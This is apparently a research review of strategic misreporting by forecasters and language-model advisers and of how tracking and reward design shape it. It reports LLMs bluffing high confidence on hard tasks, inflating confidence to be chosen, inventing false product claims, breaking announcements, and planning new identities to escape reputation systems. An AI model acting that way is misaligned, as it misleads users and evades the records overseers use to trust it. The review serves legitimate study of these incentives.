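Distance from the consensus is a poor measure of distortion because a bold forecast may honestly reflect unusual information. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (*Who Herds?*, 2006) used a test that does not require knowing that information. If analysts report the median of their own beliefs, about half of the forecasts above the consensus should turn out too high, and so should about half of those below it. If more than half of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, and more than half of those below it are too low, analysts have moved further from the consensus than their information justified. Marinovic and colleagues report that the test showed analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

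Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight. They did this more when their forecast was more favorable than the consensus. Overconfidence alone should affect good and bad news about equally, so this asymmetry suggests that incentives matter. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives explain more of the pattern than psychological bias does.

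Marinovic and colleagues estimated the size of the exaggeration in 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts of economic growth from 1972 to 2004. They combined their model with measures of how much growth varied, how much forecasts varied, and how closely the two moved together. They used these to work out how precise forecasters' private information was and how much weight it deserved. It deserved a weight of about 0.13, but forecasters gave it 0.27. If a forecaster's private information pointed to growth five percentage points above the general expectation, an honest forecast would have been about 0.7 points above that expectation, but the typical forecast would have been about 1.3 points above it.

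In their model, this means that forecasters cared more about winning a contest than about looking able. But the calculation treats each year's growth as independent and assumes that all forecasters start from the same expectation. Forecasters who use different economic models would disagree even if all were honest, which could inflate the estimate. Marinovic and colleagues also say their results are consistent with ordinary overconfidence.

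*Do financial analysts herd?* used a natural experiment and found strong evidence of herding, the opposite conclusion from another test of earnings forecasts. It relied on a model in which adding forecasters reduces the spread of forecasts only if forecasters want to move closer to one another.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Hong and colleagues compare junior analysts with senior ones, while Bernhardt and colleagues compare forecasts with what an honest analyst would have said. If senior analysts gave their private information twice its proper weight and juniors gave it one and a half times its proper weight, the juniors would stay closer to the consensus, but both groups would exaggerate. The test based on the number of forecasters measures how analysts respond to one another, so an overconfident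 analyst who also dislikes deviating from the others could produce evidence of both herding and exaggeration.

The consensus can also look like herding when nobody is herding. Take the earlier example of a quantity with a prior centered on 50 and signals as precise as the prior. If the true value is 80, the signals will average about 80, and honest experts will each move halfway from 50 towards their own signal, so their average forecast will be about 65. Pooling the signals of a large group would give a much better estimate, but each expert has correctly allowed for the weakness of a single signal. Similar forecasts are also weak evidence of herding, because even honest experts will agree if they have little private information.

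Analysts also have motives besides appearing skilled. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that optimistic analysts also had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered stocks their own firm had underwritten, accuracy mattered less for their careers and optimism mattered more. A bold, favorable forecast may therefore be an attempt to please an employer.

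The hardest problem is distinguishing strategic reporting from honest error. *Forecaster Misbehavior* found that participants in the Philadelphia survey overreacted to both private and public information about growth and inflation. A wish to stand out or overconfidence would produce overreaction, but only overconfidence fits the strong reaction to public information. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that strategic reporting can explain the apparent biases in such surveys, and that the forecasts therefore do not show what forecasters expect. This disagreement matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding track records might reduce strategic exaggeration but would not reduce honest overconfidence.

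### Named and anonymous forecasts

Comparing named with anonymous forecasts seems the obvious way to measure the effect of tracking. The Philadelphia survey's organizers hoped anonymity would relieve economists of pressure to conform and encourage them to say what they believed, including extreme views. They also recognized that forecasters might take less care if nobody could hold them accountable.

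Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*. Anonymous forecasters may have felt less pressure to stay near the consensus, or they may have exaggerated more, as Marinovic and colleagues suggest. The panels also had different members, so the difference in spread may be unrelated to anonymity.

According to industry experts, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they already prepared for publication. Preparing a second forecast takes effort, and a forecaster may worry that the survey's editor will notice the difference. If this is common, the two surveys would look alike even if reputation strongly distorted both.

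The Philadelphia survey also tracks its forecasters. Each has a permanent code number, and the organizers usually keep forecasters whose long-term accuracy is satisfactory. The organizers can connect a forecast with a person, although the public can't. Similarly, removing names from messages in a multi-agent system does not create an untracked condition if the coordinator still keeps a score for "adviser 17".

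Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* has a better comparison because it follows a policy change. Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, began to allow anonymous analyst research, and Lin compared anonymous analysts with named ones. After the change, the anonymous analysts were less optimistic and more accurate. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity caused it.

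The effect was also stronger when the analyst's brokerage had no investment banking relationship with the company, possibly because a brokerage with such a relationship still knows who wrote the forecast and can reward optimism. Hiding an adviser's identity from one audience may not help if another audience controls the rewards. The drop in optimism also suggests that anonymity reduced the pressure to please, which differs from the pressure to look competent that the reputation models describe.

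### When the Federal Reserve's debates became public

The staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings for years and kept the transcripts, but most members did not know this until 1993. The committee then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years, and it later released the older ones too. Many members served both before and after the change, so researchers can compare what the same people said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

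*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to openly disagree with the chairman's interest-rate proposals after the change. This is close to what reputational herding predicts, though members may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing the chairman or the institution.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the same change using software that sorts speech into topics. They compared less experienced members, who had more reputation still to build, with more experienced ones. They found evidence that publicity made members prepare better but also conform. On their measure of influence, based on how far a member's topics spread to later discussion, the benefit of preparation appeared larger than the harm from conformity.

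Their result complicates the case against tracking. An adviser can respond to a record by changing its report or by working harder on its answer, and a study of stated confidence alone would miss the extra work. But the committee is an imperfect comparison of advice with and without tracking, because members could already remember what their colleagues had said, and publication added a much larger audience. Members also argued about policy in words, so neither study measures distortion in a stated probability.

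### Stated confidence as a bid for influence

Hertz and colleagues come closest to measuring such distortion in people. In their task, advisers exaggerated their confidence more when the client was following a rival. The rule that multiplies weights by stated probabilities predicts this for low-standing advisers when the rival is less sure. An ignored adviser has little influence to lose, and a bold report that turns out to be right may win the client back.

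Junior analysts also have low standing, but they tend to be cautious. This is probably because a junior analyst might lose her job after a mistake, whereas the adviser in the experiment would still be there for the next round. So we can't predict from low standing alone which way an adviser will distort its reports. A coordinator that ignores weak advisers but keeps consulting them may encourage bold claims, while one that removes them after a few unusual answers may encourage herding.

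### What carries over to AI advisers

The incentives in the nested-balls experiment depend on how the evaluator rates reports, so they apply to any adviser whose behavior responds to those ratings. An AI adviser trained to earn high ratings would have the same reason to hide an orange shell at the 80% prior. A coordinator with a strong prior should therefore be most suspicious of advice that agrees with that prior.

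People responded weakly to small incentives. With experience, reporters learned to misreport at the 80% prior, where it earned them about 10 cents, but showed no learning at the 60% prior, where misreporting and honest reporting paid nearly the same. A model trained for many more rounds might respond to differences that people ignored, so the human results could understate how closely it would follow the incentive, whether that incentive favors honesty or misreporting.

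People's aversion to lying may not carry over reliably to AI agents. Developers may have trained a model to be honest, which could have a similar effect, but later training or a new prompt can weaken that effect, as the instructions in the Confidence Game may have done. The share of people who stayed honest against their own interest, 30%, is therefore a poor estimate of the share of AI advisers that would do so.

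Careers have only a rough equivalent among AI agents, because a model may never learn that a coordinator has stopped consulting it. There is also no reason to expect models to grow bolder with age, as Lamont's forecasters did. But a similar pattern could appear if the coordinator removes new advisers after a few mistakes but not established ones, because this would recreate the difference in job security.

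Human experts also vary more than copies of a model do. The experiment's average of 49% honest plans came from people who mostly lied, people who mostly told the truth and a few who adapted. Ten copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to share a reporting habit, so a coordinator can't count on a few honest ones to expose the rest.

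## Checking the predictions against language models

In the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues told a language model acting as an adviser its true odds of success, which researchers rarely know for human experts. The adviser gains from being chosen, and the game has a second round so that the listener can use what happened in the first to decide whether to choose it again.

### A game with two rounds

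The user has one task in each round. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. A finished task is worth 1. Working alone therefore leaves her with 0.50, and delegating is better only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. An able agent draws easy tasks 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. The agent sees which kind of task it has and reports either 85% or 15%. Honest agents report the true chance, while strategic ones report whatever brings in the most fees. The user starts with a probability that the agent is honest and another that it is able, and updates both by Bayes' rule. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates.

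Agents can't all report honestly in equilibrium. Suppose the user thinks half of all agents are able and expects every report to be true. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, which raises her estimate of the probability that the agent is able from 50% to 80%. If the agent fails, she assumes this was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, and her estimate stays at 80%. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and look more able, even though it will probably fail.

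The second round is the last, so a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation and always claims 85% if the user follows high reports. The user still does best to follow them if at least 64% come from easy tasks. The agent's second fee depends on whether the user still expects at least that share after the first round.

Arghal and colleagues sort reputations by what would happen if strategic agents always claimed high confidence. A reputation is *robust* if the user would keep delegating to the agent after a failure. Suppose the user puts both honesty and ability at 90%. If the agent reports high confidence and then fails, she still thinks it is 75% likely to be honest and keeps delegating to it. A strategic agent therefore loses nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task.

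A *fragile* reputation survives a success but not a failure. If the user starts with a probability of 50% for both the agent's honesty and its ability, one failure lowers her probability that it is honest to 13%, and she stops delegating. An *exposed* reputation is lost after any delegated high report, even if the agent succeeds. This can happen when the user thinks the agent is probably weak, because a high report is then likely to be a bluff. With the payoffs above, very few combinations of beliefs make a reputation exposed.

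The agent's choice is hardest when its reputation is fragile. Bluffing on a hard task earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. Admitting that the task is hard gives up today's fee, but if strategic agents always bluff, the admission proves honesty and secures the next fee. If the first round has weight *δ* in the agent's total payoff and the second has weight 1 − *δ*, bluffing is better when

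*δ* > 0.85(1 − *δ*),

which means that the first round must carry more than about 46% of the weight.

More patient agents still bluff sometimes. If they never did, the user would again excuse failures as bad luck, and she would take an admission as a sign of low ability but not of honesty. In equilibrium, they bluff just often enough to leave the user undecided about whether to trust them next time. If she initially assigns a 50% chance to an agent being honest and a 50% chance to it being capable, they bluff on about 65% of hard tasks.

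An adviser might also understate its confidence, because a task that the user doesn't delegate can't add a failure to its record. But if she delegates only after high reports, understating an easy task loses the adviser a fee. Understating helps the adviser only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. That reading makes sense only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones, since honest agents report every easy task as easy. In the equilibria where this happens, strategic agents claim 15% on all easy tasks and 85% on some hard ones, so the reports nearly reverse their meaning. Few coordinators are likely to read reports this way, so in practice the prediction is that advisers will overstate their confidence.

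### How gpt-oss-120b played

Arghal and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b, without training it, to play a strategic, able agent. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, the user's beliefs, and the weight on each round. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, and the model never played the second round. The experiment therefore tested how the model reasoned about a user described in the prompt, without any experience of losing trust.

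The model's 56% bluffing rate on hard tasks is an average over 100 combinations of beliefs and weights. The table shows this rate by reputation and by the weight on the first round.

| Agent's reputation | 5% weight on round one | 25% | 45% | 65% | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | 100% throughout |
| Fragile | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average up to 45% weight, then 100% |
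| Too poor for any delegation | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% | None |

The model bluffed more when the first round carried most of the weight, as the theory predicts for fragile reputations. But its bluffing increased in the same way when its reputation was robust and refraining from bluffing had no benefit.

The model's own payoff estimates, which the prompt asked for in each round before the model chose a report, suggest why. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at about 68%. With a hard task and a robust reputation, it was certain to receive the next-round fee but expected only 44% of it. When its estimated totals for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time. The model may have written the estimates to fit a choice it was already inclined to make. But if the estimates guided its choices, a model that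 understood the user better would have bluffed more.

Every version of the experiment included a record, so it gives only indirect evidence of what tracking does. Among agents the user was willing to trust, raising the weight on the first round from 5% to 65% increased bluffing by about 15 percentage points. In a comparison of prompts, telling the model that today's report would affect trust in the next round reduced bluffing by about 13 points. Both results suggest that the model bluffed less when it took its reputation into account. Even so, it bluffed on more than half of hard tasks when 95% of its payoff depended on the next round.

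Other changes to the prompt affected bluffing at least as much. Across five versions tested on the same 100 situations, the average bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86%. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing. In a smaller test, telling the model it was weak instead of able reduced bluffing by 11 percentage points.

### Confidence on real mathematics questions

On real questions, the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Its overconfidence doubled inside the game, from 0.096 to 0.192, across 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 mathematics questions.

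Most of that increase came from worse answers, so it should not all be called strategic exaggeration. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 3.5. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer responses or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

The drop in discrimination from 0.285 to 0.139 is more convincing. Inside the game, 56% of reports were exactly 100%, and 94% were multiples of ten percentage points, compared with 10% outside it. The theory of reputational cheap talk predicts a similar collapse into a few coarse messages, although the game prompt may also have encouraged round numbers for other reasons. Reports of at least 90% were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

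On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it reported 60% or more inside the game 65% of the time. This probably overstates the incentive's effect, because some unusually low first reports would have risen anyway if the model had been asked again.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the user loses. Suppose she believes, correctly, that half of all agents are honest and half are able. If every report were true, she would delegate the easy half of her tasks and gain 0.25 on each compared with working alone, an average of 0.125 across all her tasks.

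A quarter of her tasks are hard and go to strategic agents. If these agents bluff 56% of the time in the first round and she believes them, she loses 0.45 on each bluff. That averages 0.063 per task, about half of the possible gain. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which raises the loss to 90% of the possible gain. Over both rounds, she loses about 70% of it.

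The average loss across all situations in the experiment was 68%. Arghal and colleagues considered a user who knows how often strategic agents bluff and responds as well as she can. She would avoid only 29% of the loss. No user could avoid the other 71%, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. In the first round of the example, 78% of high reports still come from easy tasks, so even a user who knows about the bluffing does best to follow them all.

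If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do worse than one working alone unless at least 64% of agents were able. These figures are uncertain because the model never played the second round, where about two thirds of the average loss falls, and because the calculation assumes that weak agents bluff at the same rate as the able agent.

### Competing for two places

In the Confidence Game, agents benefit both from being chosen now and from having a good record. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the first benefit in an experiment without reputation, where only the current round's payoff counted. On each of 200 web-search queries, six agents competed for two places, and a coordinator chose the two with the highest stated confidence. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on smaller Qwen3 models.

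The researchers fixed each agent's search result, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it for a final report under different payoffs. In a neutral version, the agent reported again without an incentive. This control mattered because the second report still differed from the first by an average of 0.185.

The chance of being chosen raised stated confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with the neutral version. Among agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff for being chosen, 95.8% now reported a number above it. When the researchers added a Brier score to the payoff, the average increase was 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

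Averages can make a scoring rule look more effective than it is. The rule penalizes small misstatements so lightly that an adviser just below the cutoff still gains by exaggerating. Giving the score more weight leaves fewer advisers who gain this way, but some will always be close enough to the cutoff to do so.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the Brier score, 75.3% of agents below the cutoff now crossed it. These agents also saw their rivals' reports, so the calculations may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase fits the pattern in the Confidence Game, where agents seem to have exaggerated less because they understood the payoffs poorly. Payment rules that cancelled the benefit of being chosen nearly eliminated the distortion.

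### Rising confidence with no reputation at stake

Models can also become more confident when there is no record and no listener to impress. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately estimate its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and therefore average 50%.

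Some debaters faced copies of themselves and knew from the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their average confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57.1% by the end. In another version, where debaters could see each other's confidence, the average opening confidence was 63.5%, almost the same as the 64.1% in private debates between copies. This is a weak test of whether an audience matters, because the opponent did not decide who won.

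The models were older ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and current models may do better. But the result is a reason not to treat rising confidence as a sign of reputation-seeking. If a tracked adviser becomes ten points more confident over several rounds, an untracked one might have done the same.

### When a bad record restrains false claims

The strongest evidence that reputation can make models more truthful comes from a simulated market, though it concerns invented product features rather than stated confidence. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models act as merchants and write listings for buyers who prefer products with more attractive features. Even when the models were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

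The platform receives customer complaints but has no direct information about the products. Its reputation rule, CARP, lowers a merchant's rating only when complaints exceed roughly the rate that honest merchants receive by mistake. The penalty is heavier for highly rated merchants, because buyers are less likely to question their claims. Merchants with lower ratings make fewer sales.

The second part of the design, SPARC, adds a note to the merchant's prompt after its rating falls. The note warns the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and tells it to reverse the change. In one version, the lesson stays in the prompt for the remaining rounds. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions:

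| Reputation penalty | Note in the prompt | Share of added features that were false |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | High |
| No | Neutral note about reviewing the listing | Almost unchanged |
| Yes | The same neutral note | Almost unchanged |
| Yes | SPARC, with the lesson kept | 17 to 62 percentage points lower, depending on the model |

The penalty by itself did very little to reduce invented features, even though the merchants could see their ratings and sales. With SPARC, invented features fell by about 60 points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that invented the most. When the note disappeared after a round, merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

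Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. That is plausible, but the SPARC note, which tells merchants to undo their last change, appears only after a rating falls. No merchant received the note without a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of losing sales. It does show that a model can be shown that its reputation is falling without connecting the loss to its own claims.

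In a separate test, warning the models in advance that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation reduced the share of false features to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The share stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. An adviser might similarly need to understand how its record works before tracking can restrain it, but that understanding could also help it exploit the record.

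Other market simulations are less encouraging. Reputation had only mixed effects in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined whether agents would try to get around a reputation system without being told to. In a market that relied on reputation alone, probes of the agents' reasoning detected plans to return under a new identity 63.4% of the time. The agents might not have carried out these plans, but the results suggest that easy access to new identities is a practical problem.

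### The same model can be honest in one game and not in another

Models sometimes distort less than their payoffs seem to allow. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight models in a one-round game with no reputation. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's estimate to exceed it by a fixed amount, called the adviser's bias. The classic theory of cheap talk predicts vague messages. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

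The models instead tended to state the true number plus their bias. If the number was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, a typical message was 0.62. A listener who has learned the pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number. On a measure where 1 means the message reveals everything, the models averaged about 0.82 at this bias, compared with a theoretical prediction of 0.18. The results were almost the same whether the prompt emphasized honesty or told the model to maximize its payoff.

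This exaggeration is much less harmful than the kind in the Confidence Game, where hard tasks get the same report as easy ones. But it doesn't show that the models would stay this informative if being vague benefited them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their listener had already learned how to interpret each model's messages, so following the theory would have left the adviser worse off. The reasoning models could often state the right interval when the prompt gave the number of intervals that the theory allows, but they didn't do so without that hint.

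Honesty in longer games varies even more. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately planned a move, publicly announced one and then chose one to play. The agents then rated one another's trustworthiness, and the prompts for the next round included these ratings. The experiment measured broken announcements rather than misstated confidence.

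GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but only 15.3% in one where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games. In the restaurant game, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round. After they saw the results, the rate fell to 6% in the second round and then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2, playing the same game with the same trust ratings, broke at least 90% of its announcements throughout.

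Every group used trust ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings caused Claude's improvement. Seeing the payoffs may have been enough to cause it. Also, breaking an announcement isn't always harmful. Llama-4-Maverick agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if all had ordered the expensive one.

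Mixing models created another problem, because only some treated announcements as commitments. In mixed groups, Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps of up to five points that lasted through all ten rounds. Reports of "90% sure" from different models may be just as hard to compare, so a coordinator would need a separate record for each model and type of task.

### Direction and likely size

The evidence suggests that advisers overstate their confidence when they gain from being chosen. The top-two experiment provides the clearest evidence because it has a neutral control and no reputation. If the adviser who believes 70% shifted by the average amount in each study, it would report about 92% when competing for two places, 77% with a Brier score added, and 74% in the mathematics version of the Confidence Game. The shift in the Confidence Game may be smaller partly because the mathematics model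 was already 82% confident on average before the game, so its confidence had less room to rise. The 56% bluffing rate can't be converted into a comparable shift because the model had only two reports to choose from.

Concern for reputation probably reduces overstatement in these settings, which partly supports the designers' hope that tracking will discourage false confidence. The effects of about 13 and 15 points in the Confidence Game are modest compared with the bluffing that remained. The much larger reductions under SPARC came with a prompt that told merchants what to do. None of these experiments compared an adviser's stated confidence with and without a record while keeping the reward for being chosen the same, so the effect of tracking itself is still unmeasured.

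The prediction of reputational herding is also largely untested. Herding depends on the adviser knowing which answer the listener expects. The user in the Confidence Game has beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability but no opinion about the answer to a mathematics question, and the coordinator in the top-two experiment only ranks the reports. A model that overstates its confidence in both settings might still hide its doubts, or its contrary evidence, from a coordinator with a strong prior.

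The two experiments on stated confidence used prompted models. These models seem to have exaggerated less than their payoffs justified because they misjudged what exaggeration would earn. Training on the actual payoffs could correct those misjudgments.

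## Judging what reinforcement learning will teach a tracked adviser

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The model that Arghal and colleagues prompted seemed to misjudge what exaggeration would earn, but a model in training doesn't have to judge this correctly. To predict what an adviser will learn, a designer has to know which consequences of a report count towards the adviser's reward, and damage to the adviser's reputation often doesn't.

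### When reputation reaches the reward

Suppose the adviser that is 70% confident gains 0.30 in reward by reporting 90%, because the coordinator is more likely to choose it. The damage to its record then reduces its reward by 0.05 in each of the next ten rounds. Exaggerating lowers its total reward by 0.20, but whether training discourages exaggeration depends on how the designer divides the rounds into *episodes*, the stretches of activity that the algorithm rewards as a unit.

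If one episode covers all eleven rounds, the reward reflects both the gain and the damage, so training discourages the exaggeration. *MAPoRL* (2025) describes a method that could do this. It trains a group of interacting language models together, with a verifier scoring their outputs, and each model learns to maximize its expected reward from the current point on. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar method for simpler agents. They learn how to assign reputations and act on them from the rewards of their interactions, and each agent estimates its own reputation to help it account for later consequences.

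Even in a long episode, an adviser has less reason to be honest near the end. With five rounds left, the damage to its reputation reduces its future reward by only 0.25, which is less than it gains by exaggerating. An adviser that can tell how many rounds remain might therefore learn to be honest early and exaggerate late.

Now suppose the coordinator keeps its record across rounds but the algorithm rewards each round separately. The algorithm credits the exaggerated report with the full 0.30. The damage to the adviser's record lowers rewards only in later episodes, whatever the adviser reports then. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the outputs in a group start from the same damaged record, so subtracting the average cancels this shared loss. Training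 then encourages exaggeration even though it hurts the adviser in the long run.

Showing the adviser its record in the prompt doesn't solve this. The adviser can learn to respond to its standing, for example by making bolder claims when the coordinator has been ignoring it, but training doesn't reward it for improving that standing. A developer can still encourage this indirectly by comparing several versions of an adviser over hundreds of rounds and keeping the one with the best total, which will tend to be a version that protects its record.

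A designer can also base the reward only on correct answers and calibrated confidence, leaving out the coordinator's choices. The coordinator may still keep a record, but training then does not reward the adviser for impressing the coordinator. The model could still keep habits it learned from human text or earlier training.

Some designers instead include reputation in the reward. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in cooperation games receive their ordinary payoff plus a bonus proportional to their current reputation. A large bonus of this kind would give advisers the incentive for reputational herding that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe.

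### Shared weights and identity labels

Developers often run several advisers as copies of one model. Rewarding each copy individually can teach them to compete, even though they share the same weights. Suppose one copy reports 70%, another reports 90% on the same question, and the coordinator picks the second. Training then updates the shared weights, making both copies more likely to report 90% and less likely to report 70%. Eventually both report 90% and neither gains an advantage, as happens when separate advisers compete for rank.

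A shared reward changes this more than shared weights do. If both copies earn the same amount whenever the team's final answer is right, neither benefits from being the one chosen, and exaggeration lowers the reward if it leads the coordinator to a worse answer. But if both copies inflate their reports without changing their order, a coordinator that picks the highest number still makes the same choices, so a team reward can preserve discrimination while calibration drifts.

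An identity label such as "adviser 3" lets a model learn different habits for different advisers with one set of weights. If the label stays fixed and the coordinator usually trusts adviser 3, the model can learn to associate the label with good standing even if the prompt doesn't show the record. Shuffling labels between episodes prevents this, unless the prompt also shows the record.

If the models have separate weights, each one learns only from its own rewards, so it can adapt to its own reputation without any label. The designer therefore has to hide the adviser's identity from the coordinator to remove the effect of tracking from training.

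### Why a proper score does not cancel a selection benefit

Adding a Brier score to the reward does not guarantee honest reports if an adviser also benefits from being consulted. Raising a report by *d* above the private belief worsens the expected score by *d*². If the coordinator consults only advisers who report at least 80%, an adviser who believes 70% has to raise its report by 0.1 to be consulted, which worsens its expected score by 0.01. Exaggerating increases its expected reward whenever being consulted is worth more than 0.01.

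More generally, if being consulted is worth *B*, every adviser whose belief is less than √*B* below the cutoff gains by reporting the cutoff. With *B* = 0.20 and a cutoff of 80%, this includes beliefs between about 35% and 80%. These advisers all say 80%, but if their beliefs are spread evenly over that range, they are right about 58% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues' top-two experiment showed this kind of jump in prompted models. They conclude that proper scoring cannot generally prevent it unless something offsets the benefit of being chosen. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) reached a similar conclusion about experts with a stake in the decision that follows their forecast.

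Many listeners have no sharp cutoff and simply become more likely to follow an adviser as its confidence rises. Let *r* be the report and *q* the private belief, and let the chance of being chosen be σ(*k*(*r* − *τ*)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when the report equals *τ*, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. If being chosen is worth *λ*, the adviser maximizes

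*λ*σ(*k*(*r* − *τ*)) − (*r* − *q*)².

Setting the slope to zero gives

*λk*σ(1 − σ) = 2(*r* − *q*).

When *q* = 0.7, *τ* = 0.8, *λ* = 0.2 and *k* = 4, a report of 0.8 gives σ = 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.2. The right side is also 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the best report is 0.8.

The next table gives the best reports for several beliefs when being chosen is worth 0.2.

| Private belief | Gradual listener (*k* = 4) | Steep listener (*k* = 20) | Sharp cutoff at 0.8 |
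|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With the gradual listener, advisers exaggerate somewhat at every belief shown, but their reports stay well apart, so a coordinator with a long record could correct most of the exaggeration. The steep listener does more harm, because advisers who believe 50% and 90% report figures only 11 points apart. With the sharp cutoff, advisers who believe 50% and 70% give the same report.

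Training may not find all of these best reports. With the gradual listener, the adviser who believes 70% gains only about 0.01 per report by exaggerating, while luck typically moves its Brier score by about 0.18, so the algorithm might need thousands of reports to detect the gain. With the sharp cutoff, the gain is 0.19, and the adviser only has to say "80%" a few times by chance for training to reinforce it. This could happen quickly, because language models tend to produce round numbers.

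Giving the Brier score more weight helps, but only slowly. Quadrupling the weight halves the distance from the cutoff within which advisers gain by reporting the cutoff instead of what they believe, so with *B* = 0.20 an adviser who believes 58% would still report the cutoff. More weight can also cause a different problem.

### Rewards for calibration

Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted its Brier score, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right, and which reports *r*, expects

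*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*r* − *p*)².

The best report is *p*, the model's chance of being right, and an honest model then scores *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the scoring rewards the model for giving its best answer as well as an honest confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares the original model with versions trained on correctness alone and on the combined reward. Discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

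| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, because the model got more answers right, but increased it on the other tasks. In both cases the error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. The model's confidence had no effect on its reward, and the researchers asked for it only at evaluation. So an adviser can become extremely overconfident in training even without a listener to impress.

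Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped less on unfamiliar tasks, where the error was still large at 0.21. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach honest confidence when honesty earns the most reward. But the reward did not depend on whether anyone used the answer, so we can't tell from this result whether a model would still report its confidence honestly if it were also rewarded for having its answers used.

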